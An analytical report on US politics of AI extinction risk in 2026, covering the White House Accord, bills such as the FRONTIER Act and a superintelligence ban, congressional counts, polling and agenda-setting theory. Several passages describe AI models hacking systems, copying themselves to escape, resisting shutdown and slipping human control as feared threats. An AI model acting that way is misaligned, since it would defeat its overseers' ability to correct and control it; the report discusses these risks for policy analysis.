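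Trump and his staff gave different reasons for the change. At the UN he said that "artificial" made the intelligence "sound fake". The White House said in a statement that the technology now far exceeded what people had imagined when American scientists named the field seventy years earlier, and that today's systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence and "amplify human ingenuity" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

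The official reason is closer to the researchers' worry than Trump probably intended. Researchers use "superintelligence" only for machines they fear losing control of, but the administration now uses the word for software that answers customers' emails. After the speech, an X user asked Grok, Musk's chatbot, to explain the difference, and it gave the researchers' definition, attributing it to Bostrom and others.

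The order also makes some ideas hard to express in official language. In the new vocabulary, the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence would appear to ban all AI. An official who wants to write about the specific danger of machines beyond human control needs another phrase, such as "loss of control". Other governments are unlikely to have this difficulty soon. The Associated Press found that world leaders who spoke after Trump at the UN kept saying "artificial intelligence", and RedState doubted that the new name would stick, although it supported his policy.

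### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. It is two pages long, and one page is signatures. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* says it also bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives who signed with him were Sundar Pichai of Google; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; Greg Brockman of OpenAI; Musk of xAI; Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips; and Amodei, whom Trump had accused two weeks earlier of pretending to be an angel.

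Each company that trains and releases frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, promises four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, particularly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed;
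- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors.

The layers resemble a large company's accounting, in which one department keeps the books, another checks them, an outside firm audits both and a board committee reads the results. But financial auditors follow common standards that the companies they audit do not write. Business Standard points out that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The Accord leaves the companies to meet regularly and develop standards together.

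The reports go to each company's own board, whereas Biden's order required companies to send safety test results to the government. The four layers also don't set a point at which a company must stop, although sixteen companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one.

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Accord creates no new legal duty, though its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump had not conceded that much in any of his posts. Zuckerberg, whose company had stayed away from the 2023 extinction statement, called the Accord a significant positive step and said it should give people more confidence that each lab's technology would work as intended.

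For two months the promises had no deadlines. On 3 December, Reuters reported, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It will be easy to verify that the companies have hired auditors but harder to tell whether the audits are any good, because an auditor can only test a company's controls against some standard, and the minimum standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

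### The case for pressing ahead, and the replies

Trump's main argument is about China. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote on 21 September, and he told the UN that the United States was well ahead and would stay there. On this view, a country that slows down gives its rival control of the most important technology of the century, a danger more certain than any from AI itself. RedState offers some evidence of the American lead, counting 376 data centres in China and between 4,767 and 5,427 in the United States. The number of data centres is a poor measure of the quality of a country's AI, but few people in September disputed that America was ahead.

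The argument assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, which the researchers who fear extinction deny. If a system escapes its makers, it does not matter much whether they were American. The break-ins of that summer happened at the leading American companies while they were ahead. Trump's own estimate of the lead also weakens his argument, because a country that is a year ahead could spend part of that year on safety and still be ahead, which a country only a few weeks ahead could not do.

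A better reply for Trump would be that nobody can be sure China would slow down too. On 14 September he wrote that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". But in July Xi had called for international cooperation and said that AI should not end up in the hands of one country. The day before Trump's posts, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangered the country's security. He was worried about foreign powers using AI to disturb social order and about the hacking abilities of American models, so his warning is weak evidence that China's leaders fear losing control of their own models. China's agreement would matter most to any global control of AI, which Trump had publicly rejected. But TV3 reported that the two governments were considering a special channel for discussing AI before Xi's visit to Washington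 on 24 September.

Trump's second argument is growth. He has said that AI could account for as much as 25% of the country's economic output, and that he won't stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. But the people with most to lose from a slowdown were asking for one. A sceptic can reasonably suspect their motives, because rules often protect big companies from smaller rivals, and executives who ask for a coordinated slowdown know their competitors would have to slow down too. That suspicion does not explain Coxon, who gave up his job, or Hubinger, who had nothing obvious to gain by telling the public that his employer's industry might kill them.

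Trump also maintains that existing law is enough. "That's why we have the Department of Justice," he wrote, and the force he announced was to work through the courts. The threat of prosecution may deter people from using AI for crimes such as fraud or hacking. Prosecution works less well when a model does something its developers did not intend, because it is unclear whom to charge, and it would be impossible after an extinction. The other guardrail Trump offered was a clever president, but he leaves office in January 2029.

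Trump also compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change, on 14, 21 and 22 September. The facts do not support the comparison, though it is fair in outline to discount predictions of disaster from people whose earlier ones were wrong. The Associated Press traced the "12 years" to a 2018 UN report, which said that the world might pass 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming within about that time, not that everyone would die. Trump also told the assembly that the planet had cooled, but it has warmed by about 0.45 degrees in the past 12 years, according to US government measurements.

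He was also mostly wrong about who was giving the warnings. Guterres fit the description, having named both runaway AI and the climate crisis as existential threats a week before the speech. But the September warnings came mainly from people in the AI industry: Amodei, Altman, Musk and researchers such as Coxon.

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, thought neither Trump nor Guterres was helping. He told the Associated Press that Guterres had turned the subject into "a science-fiction movie" and Trump had turned it into "a nonissue". He thought the useful question was which mechanisms would give people adequate control over powerful autonomous systems. His criticism is a little unfair to Guterres, who had also asked for additional safeguards and channels of communication between rivals. It is fairer to Trump, whose speech offered only a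 role for the Justice Department and general encouragement.

### Ridicule in public, controls on paper

Trump signed the Accord eight days after his post about AI killing everyone. He had told the public that the danger was invented, and then he asked companies to guard against models that hack into systems on their own. The Accord also asks companies to monitor their models' "alignment", the term researchers use.

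He may not have seen a contradiction. The long extracts from the Accord in The Western Journal cover hacking, germs, chemicals and technology that fails to behave "as intended", but they don't mention extinction or people losing control of AI. He could have thought all of these were real problems and still regarded the end of humanity as a fantasy. His June 2026 order, which selected models by their hacking ability, fits this reading. Whatever he believed, the Accord also let him respond, without a new law or regulator, to executives and investors who wanted something done.

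But the same controls would matter if the researchers were right. Coxon feared systems that could hack anything and gather resources for themselves, and the first layer of the Accord is supposed to catch models that have begun to do this. So Trump's words and his policy do differ, but less than they seem to. He rejected the worst outcome by name, but he accepted, on a voluntary basis, a few of the precautions that people who fear it recommend.

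Trump mentioned the catastrophe repeatedly but left it out of the document, whereas Biden's order covered loss of control and his remarks at the signing did not. The minimum standards due on 31 January will probably come out before Trump's next address to Congress. In his last address, nearly everything he said about AI concerned a deal he had made with technology companies.

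## How much do Congress and voters care?

Dozens of members of Congress now say that AI could cause a catastrophe, and most Americans tell pollsters they see at least a moderate risk of one. But Congress has passed no law governing the most capable models. Voters say they worry about AI when asked about it, but they have seldom named it unprompted as the country's main problem. When AI was on the ballot in November 2026, the question was usually whether to allow data centres.

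### Altman's hearing and the Schumer forums

Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered by discussing jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman still hadn't said what his worst fear was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would do significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

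Sam Altman asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. He proposed testing whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild. The first famous congressional hearing on AI raised extinction only through an old quotation, and the senator who read it out immediately offered a milder interpretation.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held three AI briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums" behind closed doors, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. One forum, in December 2023, dealt with doomsday scenarios. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank sceptical of such fears, told the senators that most of these scenarios depended on "God-like AI". In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer and three colleagues, published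 a 31-page roadmap of subjects on which they saw agreement. They left committees to draft bills, and no bill on catastrophic risk passed.

Interest then faded but did not disappear. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing at which Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country's loss of control could produce an independent superintelligence that everyone would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. According to Raw Story, Anthropic's 2026 announcement that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly revived attention in Congress as a whole.

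### Counting the members who have spoken

Two people have used AI to try to count the members of Congress who take the danger from AI seriously. Roe (2026), in *What Washington says about AGI*, had Claude search for every member's public statements. A second model then scored each member on several measures, including belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks) and concern about existential risk. Claude found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members. About 20 members took AGI seriously.

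Some members of Congress took AGI seriously without fearing it. Of the 21 members Roe lists, he describes 11 as concerned about safety without much qualification, and only two of those, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Nathaniel Moran of Texas, are Republicans. Seven others worried mainly about losing a race with China or showed no clear interest in safety. Six of those were Republicans, and the seventh was Elissa Slotkin, who had listed AI among global threats in her response to Trump's 2025 address. Roe checked the quotations and called the scores noisy.

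By November the numbers were much higher. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) used Claude to grade the members of the next Congress and found that 42 senators and 120 House members, about 30% of Congress, had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Amram then checked the grades of nearly every senator but fewer of the House members.

The two counts do not show an eightfold increase, because they measured different things. Roe counted lawmakers who believed that very capable AI was coming, while Amram counted those worried about catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to make a virus. They also covered different Congresses. Some of the increase must be real, though, because dozens of lawmakers issued new statements in September 2026. Neither total shows how many have spoken specifically about extinction.

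Whether members of Congress divide by party also depends on the question. Roe saw no party split over whether AGI was coming, but most of the members most worried about existential risk were Democrats. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted 256 members by their general attitude to AI, invited all of them to correct the results, and found the results "strikingly partisan".

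### Hinton's year

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew comments from members of Congress who had rarely spoken about AI. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported that Democrats led the calls for new rules and that a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Among the Republicans, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, spoke of "catastrophic risks" on a daytime television show, and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Hawley demanded details from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack.

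House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed an emergency session to regulate AI, telling CNN that it would lose the race to China, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He wanted members to meet with company heads instead. On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) had published a letter asking Johnson for open hearings with the chief executives.

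Geoffrey Hinton came to the Capitol on 16 September at the invitation of Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. Asked how long lawmakers had to set safeguards, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). His reason was that AI had begun to design better AI, and he expected this to get out of control unless people slowed it down. He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl".

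This was a closed briefing rather than formal testimony. There was no transcript or oath, and Hinton gave his estimate to reporters afterwards, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026). Sanders had invited both parties, but the only Republican who came was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana.

Kennedy took the warning seriously. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026) reports that he said Congress had to act if there was even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species that endangered humanity, and that Congress wasn't ready to. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has made the same argument for a one-in-a-thousand chance. Kennedy had tried to use unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that any one senator can block, to pass a bill to stop AI agents from escaping human control. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican worried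 about the effect on innovation, blocked it.

Two weeks later, on 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo testified before Hawley's subcommittee on disaster management. Kokotajlo had led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario, which JD Vance had read. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence by automating their own research, and that he saw about a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. He said people would then be like a board of directors that depended on AI systems to explain what the company was doing. The day before the hearing, Trump had signed a voluntary accord that left the monitoring to those same companies.

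### The FRONTIER Act

The bill with the best claim to bipartisan support began as a 269-page draft, released on 4 June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Up to eight House committees would have had to consider it, so the two split it into smaller bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of these passed the Science Committee in July and that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

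The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors. By Saxena's account, the bill would require companies that train the most capable models to publish information about them, plan how to handle severe risks, report safety incidents to the government and let outside reviewers check their work. Smaller developers would have lighter duties. A new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

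Companies choose their own auditors under the White House Accord, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government decides who may audit and can stop a company.

Supporters of the bill disagree about whether that power comes early enough. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. The objection is serious for anyone worried about loss of control, because a system that can evade its developers may also be able to ignore a suspension order. In June, one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

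The draft's treatment of state law drew the most opposition. For three years, it would override state rules on how companies build AI models, but not state rules on how people use them. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law. A weak federal law could therefore leave the country with less protection than it has now, which is probably why safety groups examined the details closely. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte's counterargument that developers need clear rules and that the law must not undermine American innovation.

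In September, Obernolte hoped that the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing in November and that a combined package would be ready for a floor vote in December. This Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a much more drastic bill on 3 September and unveiled it on the 23rd. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligence if it has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system also counts if it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government.

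Nobody could build or deploy such a system. Companies would also have to pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would watch for dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command, and ensure that developers removed them. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve (a "corporate death penalty"). The United States would have to seek international agreements to stop superintelligence worldwide.

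Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) nevertheless said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that couldn't agree on much milder rules. Sanders had found common ground on AI with Steve Bannon, who has no vote in Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that both opposed data centres.

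Opponents have a good argument about the bill's definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Under the sponsors' summary, a system meets the definition if it matches people at a broad range of tasks, even if it threatens no one. The test based on disempowering humanity is closer to what researchers fear, but it would be much harder to apply, because an agency would have to judge whether a system could overthrow a government before it tried.

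Sanders made the case again on the Senate floor on 2 December. He called AI a national emergency and said there was "a real possibility" that it could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he will reintroduce the bill in January. If a president said the same in a State of the Union address, it would count as an endorsing mention by any definition.

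Other members have proposed narrower bills. The table shows the last reported stage of each.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Licensed outside reviewers; power to suspend development | In committee; hearing hoped for in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | Introduced 23 July; Lieu hoped for a vote in 2026 |
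| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced 9 September |
| Senate bill on catastrophic risk | Klobuchar (D), with Cruz (R) and Thune (R) | Testing of models with government experts | No text in mid-September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI | Introduced; Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January |

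Rep. Ted Lieu complained that he couldn't name "a single law passed this term" by House Republican leaders with any guardrails on AI, according to his office. That is slightly unfair, since the Take It Down Act, which covers AI-generated intimate images, passed during the same term, but he is right about advanced models. Senate Majority Leader John Thune is behind only one bill in the table, which he has been working on with Amy Klobuchar. By July, that work had been under way "for quite a while," in his words. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, in the Hindustan Times, describes the bill's target as nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible. The bill could become law without Congress taking any position on whether an AI system might escape control.

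### Campaign money and the midterms

AI companies and their investors prepared for the 2026 elections well before Coxon resigned. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and raised about $125 million by the end of that year. It opposes strict regulation, especially by states, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored his state's frontier safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

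These sums are from before the main campaign, but they show the early imbalance. They are weaker evidence of what voters care about, because a super PAC can attack a candidate on any subject. A group that opposes a candidate's AI bill may run advertisements about immigration instead if it expects them to work better.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The strongest evidence that AI itself moved votes comes from local ballots, where voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Sanders called this "an unmistakable message" to Congress. The results clearly show opposition to data centres, but they don't show how many voters fear extinction from AI. Many people blame data centres for higher electricity prices, and some neighbours may have voted against them because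 of the noise.

### What Democrats say they will do

Democrats will run the committees from 3 January and be able to issue subpoenas. Before the election, House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised that AI would be a priority. Ro Khanna of California wants a federal regulator like those for aircraft and nuclear power. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, has said that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today". Amram gave Van Hollen an A and Schumer a B. Among possible presidential candidates, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland has published a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California has ordered faster work on independent oversight.

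The investigations that members have announced are more varied and mostly less apocalyptic. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) list them in members' own words in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The most recent Democratic entries, from 25 November to 1 December, concern Google's treatment of schools that turn off AI for students, the arrival of advanced Nvidia chips in China, and surveillance technology that the Department of Homeland Security buys. Casar, the House sponsor of the superintelligence ban, signed the letter about Google and schools.

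Any law would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, which Democrats cannot reach alone. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says they might get some help from sceptical Republicans but will probably struggle. Amram is more hopeful, partly because he regards Trump as a populist who might change his mind if enough voters wanted him to. Trump's posts in September give little support for that, although he signed an accord that mentions future laws. The new Congress can hold hearings without his consent, and so at least keep the subject in the news.

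### How many Americans fear extinction?

In September 2026, a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI could destroy humanity one day. It also found that 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced models, while 31% wanted it to continue. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported the results on 16 September, eight days after Coxon quit, so alarming news coverage may have raised the figures.

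The 63% combines people who thought the risk was certain with people who thought it was "moderate". Someone who sees a moderate risk of a distant disaster may not worry much about it. Other pollsters have asked about the same fear in different words and got very different answers.

| Pollster and date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | They were concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% |
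| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI threatened the future of humanity | 61% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, out of several | 4% |
| YouGov, summer 2025 | They were concerned that AI might end the human race | 43% |
| Politico, September 2026 | There was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% |

The 20-point gap between YouGov's 43% and Politico's 63% a year later doesn't show that fear jumped, because Reuters/Ipsos had already got 61% in 2023 with a question about as loose as Politico's. The two YouGov polls used nearly the same question two years apart and show little change. A large rise after September 2026 is quite possible, but only a pollster repeating an old question could confirm it.

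The 4% result from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, is the most useful for judging how strongly people fear AI, because respondents had to choose among possible causes of extinction. Nuclear war was chosen by 42%. In the same survey, 59% supported the 2023 extinction statement. Most people agree that AI is an extinction risk when a pollster suggests it, but in 2023 very few put AI first.

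### Concern and salience

Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others. The usual measure is a question Gallup has asked for decades about the most important problem facing the country, which people answer in their own words. In 2025, answers about computers and advancing technology came to around 1% or less, while the economy, immigration and the government itself drew far more. The share may well have grown since the break-ins at Hugging Face and the warnings of September 2026, but it would have to grow many times over to rival inflation.

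Unease about AI was widespread. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that about 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. Support is this broad partly because "rules" can mean many things. Johns Hopkins University found in 2026 that nearly 80% wanted guardrails on AI in medical care and therapy, which a politician could support without addressing superintelligence.

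When pollsters ask about particular harms, more Americans are concerned about job losses than extinction. In August 2025, Reuters/Ipsos found 71% concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% concerned about the electricity it uses. A separate YouGov poll that summer found 43% concerned about AI ending the human race, so the gap is approximate. The order also matches the results of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

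Data centres have since made electricity a more pressing issue. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, nearly half of them strongly. This is better evidence of how much voters care than most polls on AI because it matches how people voted in November.

Children's safety is harder to place on the same scale, but politicians treat it as a popular cause. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI, after opponents warned that it would undermine state laws protecting children. No proposal about extinction has had a recorded vote in the full Senate.

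### Party differences

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI at the end of 2025, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats telling Pew they were more concerned than excited. But Republicans were more likely to trust the government, then run by Trump, to regulate AI effectively.

By September 2026, a partisan gap had opened over AI's environmental effects. In an Associated Press poll published on the 16th, about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about these effects, up from about half in 2025. About half of independents and four in ten Republicans were as concerned. The parties were closer on limiting new data centres, which about 60% of respondents overall supported.

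That poll came out two days after Trump first called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax, too soon to show whether Republican voters followed him. Giella reports that public sentiment towards AI worsened after the midterms, but the Gallup and Politico figures she cites are for Americans as a whole. Republican voters could move either way. Many tend to adopt Trump's view once he has taken a strong one, but his dismissal also put him at odds with Bannon and with rural voters who don't want data centres nearby.

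Republicans in Congress had split by then. Johnson and Paul resisted new restrictions, while Cruz, Hawley, Kennedy, Luna and Moran had asked for some kind of action on AI's dangers after the summer's break-ins. None of the five had endorsed the superintelligence ban.

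## What decides which problems enter the address?

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get the attention of officials, the press and the public while others do not. Political scientists often study it through the State of the Union address, because presidents have given one almost every year and must choose what to include. Their work suggests that presidents follow public concern on some issues and the news on others. Nearly all of it deals with broad subjects such as crime or foreign policy, so it is only a rough guide to when a president might mention the risk of human extinction from AI.

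### Problems, proposals and political moments

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the usual starting point. Kingdon wanted to know why officials in Washington take up one problem and not another that seems just as bad. He borrowed from an older account of organisations as "garbage cans", in which people with favourite solutions go looking for problems to attach them to. As Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, explains, Kingdon distinguished three streams of activity that run mostly independently of one another:

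- in the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem that government should deal with, often after a disaster or complaints from the public;
- in the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, and the workable ones last longest;
- in the politics stream, elections, interest groups and changes in the public mood make action easier or harder.

A subject gets onto the agenda when someone joins a problem, a proposal and favorable political conditions during a "policy window", a short period that a crisis or an election may open. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They can be lobbyists, officials or academics, and many have had a proposal ready for years.

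By December 2026, AI extinction had a place in all three of Kingdon's streams (problems, policies and politics). The summer's break-ins had made loss of control look like a practical problem, members of Congress had written bills, and the midterms had given Democrats both chambers. But the politics were favourable only in Congress. The president had called the fear of extinction a hoax, and he could defend his existing policy, the voluntary Accord, without mentioning it. On Kingdon's account, the subject therefore has a better chance in congressional committees than in the president's speech.

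Kingdon's framework is easier to apply to the past than to the future. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) notes that Kingdon's book has more than 30,000 citations, and that critics accuse its users of defining and measuring its main concepts inconsistently. If researchers don't define an open policy window in advance, almost any outcome will seem to fit the framework afterwards.

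The economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that Americans rarely concentrate on one domestic problem for long, even if it is important and remains largely unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. At first, few people notice the problem. The public then discovers it with alarm and believes it can be solved, realises how much a solution would cost, and becomes less interested. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals. In a handbook chapter on the article, *Anthony Downs, "Up and Down with Ecology"*, Gupta (2015) stresses that public attention follows this cycle more than it follows real conditions.

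The fear of AI extinction followed a similar course between 2023 and 2025, when governments' alarm gave way to worry about economic growth. Their safety institutes carried on, which fits Downs's view that organisations founded in the excited stage often outlive it. The revival of September 2026 fits his account less well because it involved many more members of Congress than the first wave. Critics have said that Downs listed too many stages and overlooked ways attention can last.

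If the cycle holds, a problem's chance of entering the address depends on how long public concern stays at its peak. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) compared public concern with changes in the organisation of government and found that official activity peaked either while concern was highest or just afterwards. An address in early 2027 would come several months after the September alarm, so it would be well timed only if the alarm had lasted until then.

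Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones reported in 1993 that attention to a subject could stay nearly unchanged for many years and then jump, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. During the quiet years, a small group holds what they called a policy monopoly, controlling both how people understand the issue and which institutions deal with it. The monopoly breaks when outsiders get the issue into a new institution or persuade people to see it differently. In their best-known case, people stopped seeing American nuclear power as progress and began seeing it as a danger.

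American politicians have mostly treated AI as an economic and strategic matter. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal AI agenda, found that AI ethics campaigners were remarkably successful at getting attention, but that officials added their concerns to a traditional policy of promoting innovation without replacing it. Trump's posts of September 2026 can be read as a defence of the economic and strategic view against people who wanted to redefine AI as a danger. In January, Democratic committee chairs will give the view of AI as a danger a new base in Congress.

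No address so far has mentioned AI extinction. That would be good evidence that the next one won't either if attention grew steadily, but it is weaker evidence if attention stays flat and then jumps. The theory doesn't predict when a jump will come.

### Coding the address statement by statement

Researchers have sorted every address by topic, so they can measure how much attention each topic receives. *State of the Union Speeches* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard data, as part of the Policy Agendas Project. It divides each speech into "quasi-statements", sentences or parts of sentences that express a single idea, and gives each one a topic from a fixed list. The list has 20 major topics, such as health, defence and energy, with narrower ones under them. The project uses the same list for congressional hearings and for answers to Gallup's question about the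 most important problem, so researchers can compare how much of a speech, how many hearings and how much public concern went to health in a given year.

The project's 20 major topics do not include AI. Coders classify each statement by its main subject, and much of what presidents have said about AI was mainly about something else. The project lists electricity under energy, so Trump's 2026 promise about data centres and power bills would probably count as energy. His praise for a law on faked images would probably go under crime or civil rights. Anyone who looked only at technology would miss most of what he said about AI that night.

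Topic codes also leave out the speaker's opinion. *Staying on the democratic script* (Cavari, Mate and Sebők, 2024), which follows the project's method, counts mentions without recording how concrete a message is, how the president frames it or which side he takes. Its coders judged each sentence without its context. Under these rules, a warning that AI could kill everyone and a joke about people who believe that warning would get the same code, and the sentence "We have to keep it under control" might get none.

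Cavari and colleagues also show the limits of labelling sentences by machine. Human coders labelled about 415,000 sentences from presidents' everyday remarks by topic, and the researchers used some of these to train a language model. The model then labelled the other 1.38 million, along with all 20,595 sentences in 73 addresses from Truman to Trump. It chose the right topic about 89% of the time, which is excellent for comparing health with defence over seventy years. But at that rate, about 30 of the roughly 280 sentences in an average address would be mislabelled, which is probably more than any president has yet spent on AI in one address.

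The codes are more useful for showing how crowded the address is. About a third of the sentences contain no policy, which leaves roughly 185 per speech for 20 topics. Some topics regularly take up far more than an equal share. In the everyday remarks, international affairs and the economy took up about 40% of the policy content, while technology was one of eight topics with less than 2% each. A president who wanted to mention extinction from AI would be choosing it over another subject that already had a department, a budget and supporters asking for a mention.

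### What makes presidents talk about an issue

*The President's Domestic Agenda, Divided Government, and the Relationship to the Public* (Cummins 2006) is the most direct test of whether public worry gets a subject into the speech. Cummins counted the sentences on crime, on education, and on health and social welfare in the annual messages from 1954 to 2000, and compared the counts with the share of Americans who named each subject as the country's most important problem just before the speech. His models controlled for inflation, unemployment, the president's approval rating, votes in Congress the year before, and whether the president's party controlled Congress.

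Public concern made a large difference for education, a small one for crime and no reliable difference for health and social welfare. When the share of the public naming education was 2 points higher, the speech had about 10 more sentences on it. For crime, a 7.5-point rise went with only 2 more sentences, and the result barely met the loosest usual standard of statistical significance. The education figure also needs caution, because concern and talk about schools were both unusually high in the 1990s. Cummins's check for patterns over time that his model had not explained gave a value of 3.1, and values above about 2 are a warning sign.

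These results don't provide a threshold for AI. If presidents treated AI as they treated education, one extra point of public concern would add about five sentences to the address, but if they treated it like crime, adding one sentence would take more than three points. At the low share of people who named AI in 2025, the two estimates lead to very different forecasts.

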